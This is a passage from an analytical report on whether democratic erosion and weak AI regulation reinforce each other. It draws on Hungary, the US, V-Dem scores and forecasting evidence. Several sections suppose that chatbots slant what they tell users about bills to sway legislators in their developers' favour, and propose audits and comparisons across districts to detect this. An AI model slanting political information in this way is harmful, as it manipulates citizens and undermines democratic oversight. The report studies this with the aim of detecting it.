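| V-Dem score | Yes, in hindsight | No |
| Legal changes to courts and media regulation | Yes | No |
| Concentration of media ownership | Partial; the largest merger came in 2018 | No |
| Election results | No | Not before the vote |
| Independent opinion polls | No | Yes |
| AI influence | No | No |

By about 2014, Hungary's V-Dem score had fallen by roughly 0.2, enough to cross almost any warning threshold. But an observer in 2014 could not have seen this in a V-Dem annual report, because those began in 2017. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for every past year when it updates the data. Observers could, however, see the legal changes to courts and media regulation at the time.

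A test based on election results can miss the early stages of a democratic decline. Fidesz won in Hungary in 2010 and 2014, but governments in healthy democracies often win twice in a row. The AI signs would also have been absent, but rightly, since Fidesz did not need AI to weaken democracy.

The signs of decline were poor at predicting recovery. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues named Chad, Gabon and South Korea as the countries closest to joining their list of improving ones. They did not name Hungary, where voters removed Fidesz a month later. The list was not meant to predict elections, because it records changes that had happened by the end of 2025. Independent polls did show Hungary's opposition ahead, so a warning system should track voting intentions as well as how institutions perform.

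Even a correct warning that a democracy is declining is weak evidence of whether the damage will last. V-Dem listed South Korea as a declining country only a year before it recovered.

Researchers can't tell from one country how often a sign is a false alarm. They would also need to count the governments that enlarged a court or replaced a media regulator without weakening democracy.

### Telling the loop from a shared cause

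Weak democracy and weak AI law can appear together without either causing the other. Suppose 20 of 100 countries elect a leader who dislikes limits on both presidents and companies. Of these 20, 16 lose democratic capacity and 15 drop their AI rules. Among the other 80, eight lose capacity and 20 drop their rules. Suppose also that the two events are unrelated within each group.

| | Countries that lost capacity | Share of them that dropped AI rules | Countries that kept capacity | Share of them that dropped AI rules |
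|---|---|---|---|---|
| With such a leader | 16 | 75% | 4 | 75% |
| Without such a leader | 8 | 25% | 72 | 25% |
| All countries | 24 | 58% | 76 | 28% |

Countries that lost democratic capacity are twice as likely as others to drop their AI rules, even though there is no loop. The difference disappears when researchers compare countries with the same kind of leader.

The United States may have a shared cause of this kind. In 2025 its score for legislative checks fell sharply, and in December President Trump moved against state AI laws. The score had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, before ChatGPT existed. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that democratic drift makes AI safeguards unlikely, and that AI did not cause the drift but could institutionalise it. If so, step 3 may be operating even though AI did not start the process.

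A court ruling can also weaken democracy and AI regulation at once. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down protections against removing the leaders of independent agencies. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts considered the decision a threat to democracy. The decision could also leave the head of a future AI agency more exposed to pressure from the White House, but AI played no part in it.

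Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the loop from a shared cause:

- **Order of events.** The use of AI influence has to come before the institution weakens, and the institution has to weaken before the rule does.
- **Differences in exposure.** If a slanted chatbot changed legislators' votes, the change should be larger in districts where more people used it. Clinton and Enamorado used the same logic when they compared districts with and without Fox News.
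- **Other industries.** If enforcement falls by 30% in banking and medicine and by 35% for AI, most of the fall probably has a general cause. This comparison works less well if AI influence weakened the whole legislature, because rules for every industry would then suffer.

Records of individual events could trace one actor through all four steps. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) notes that such records show erosion in more detail than national scores but are harder to compare across countries. For an inspection bill, the records would cover what a developer's chatbot told users about the bill, which legislators changed their positions, what happened to the bill, and whether the developer's political reach then grew.

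Bright Line Watch already tracks a simpler link between money and government favours. One of its forecasting questions was whether a federal department would give a company a benefit worth $100 million after the company spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security gave the prison company GEO Group a contract of that size without competition, after the company donated $1 million to a super PAC linked to Trump. The timing does not prove that the donation secured the contract.

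Human forecasters put the chance of such an event at 13% even after the evidence was public. Two AI forecasting systems put it above 90%, and one of them cited the GEO Group contract, which led the forecasting platform to count the event as having happened. AI could therefore help people find links between political spending and official decisions, including decisions that favour AI companies.

### Observations that would count against the loop

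Evidence against the loop has to come from tests that could have detected it. The lack of documented slant in chatbots is weak evidence because nobody audits them regularly. If several years of audits, including in the weeks before elections, found no shift towards developers' interests, that would count against the version of the loop that depends on chatbots. It would not count against a version that depends on surveillance or social media feeds.

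Step 3 would be less plausible if countries with falling democracy scores kept passing and enforcing AI rules that protect citizens. There is some evidence of this in the US, where Illinois required independent audits of AI developers after V-Dem recorded the sharp fall in Congress's score. But this was a state law, and state governments can keep working while the federal government weakens.

Step 4 would fail if companies that escaped a rule gained no more political influence than companies that remained under it. The claim would also be weaker if the loop gain were negative, with attempts to manipulate politics with AI usually leading to stricter rules, as one suspected case did in California.

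If the new Congress restores its oversight of the president but AI bills still die in committee, weak oversight was probably not the main obstacle. If Congress passes a strict AI law and the president vetoes it, the constitution's ordinary rules would explain the failure without any loop.
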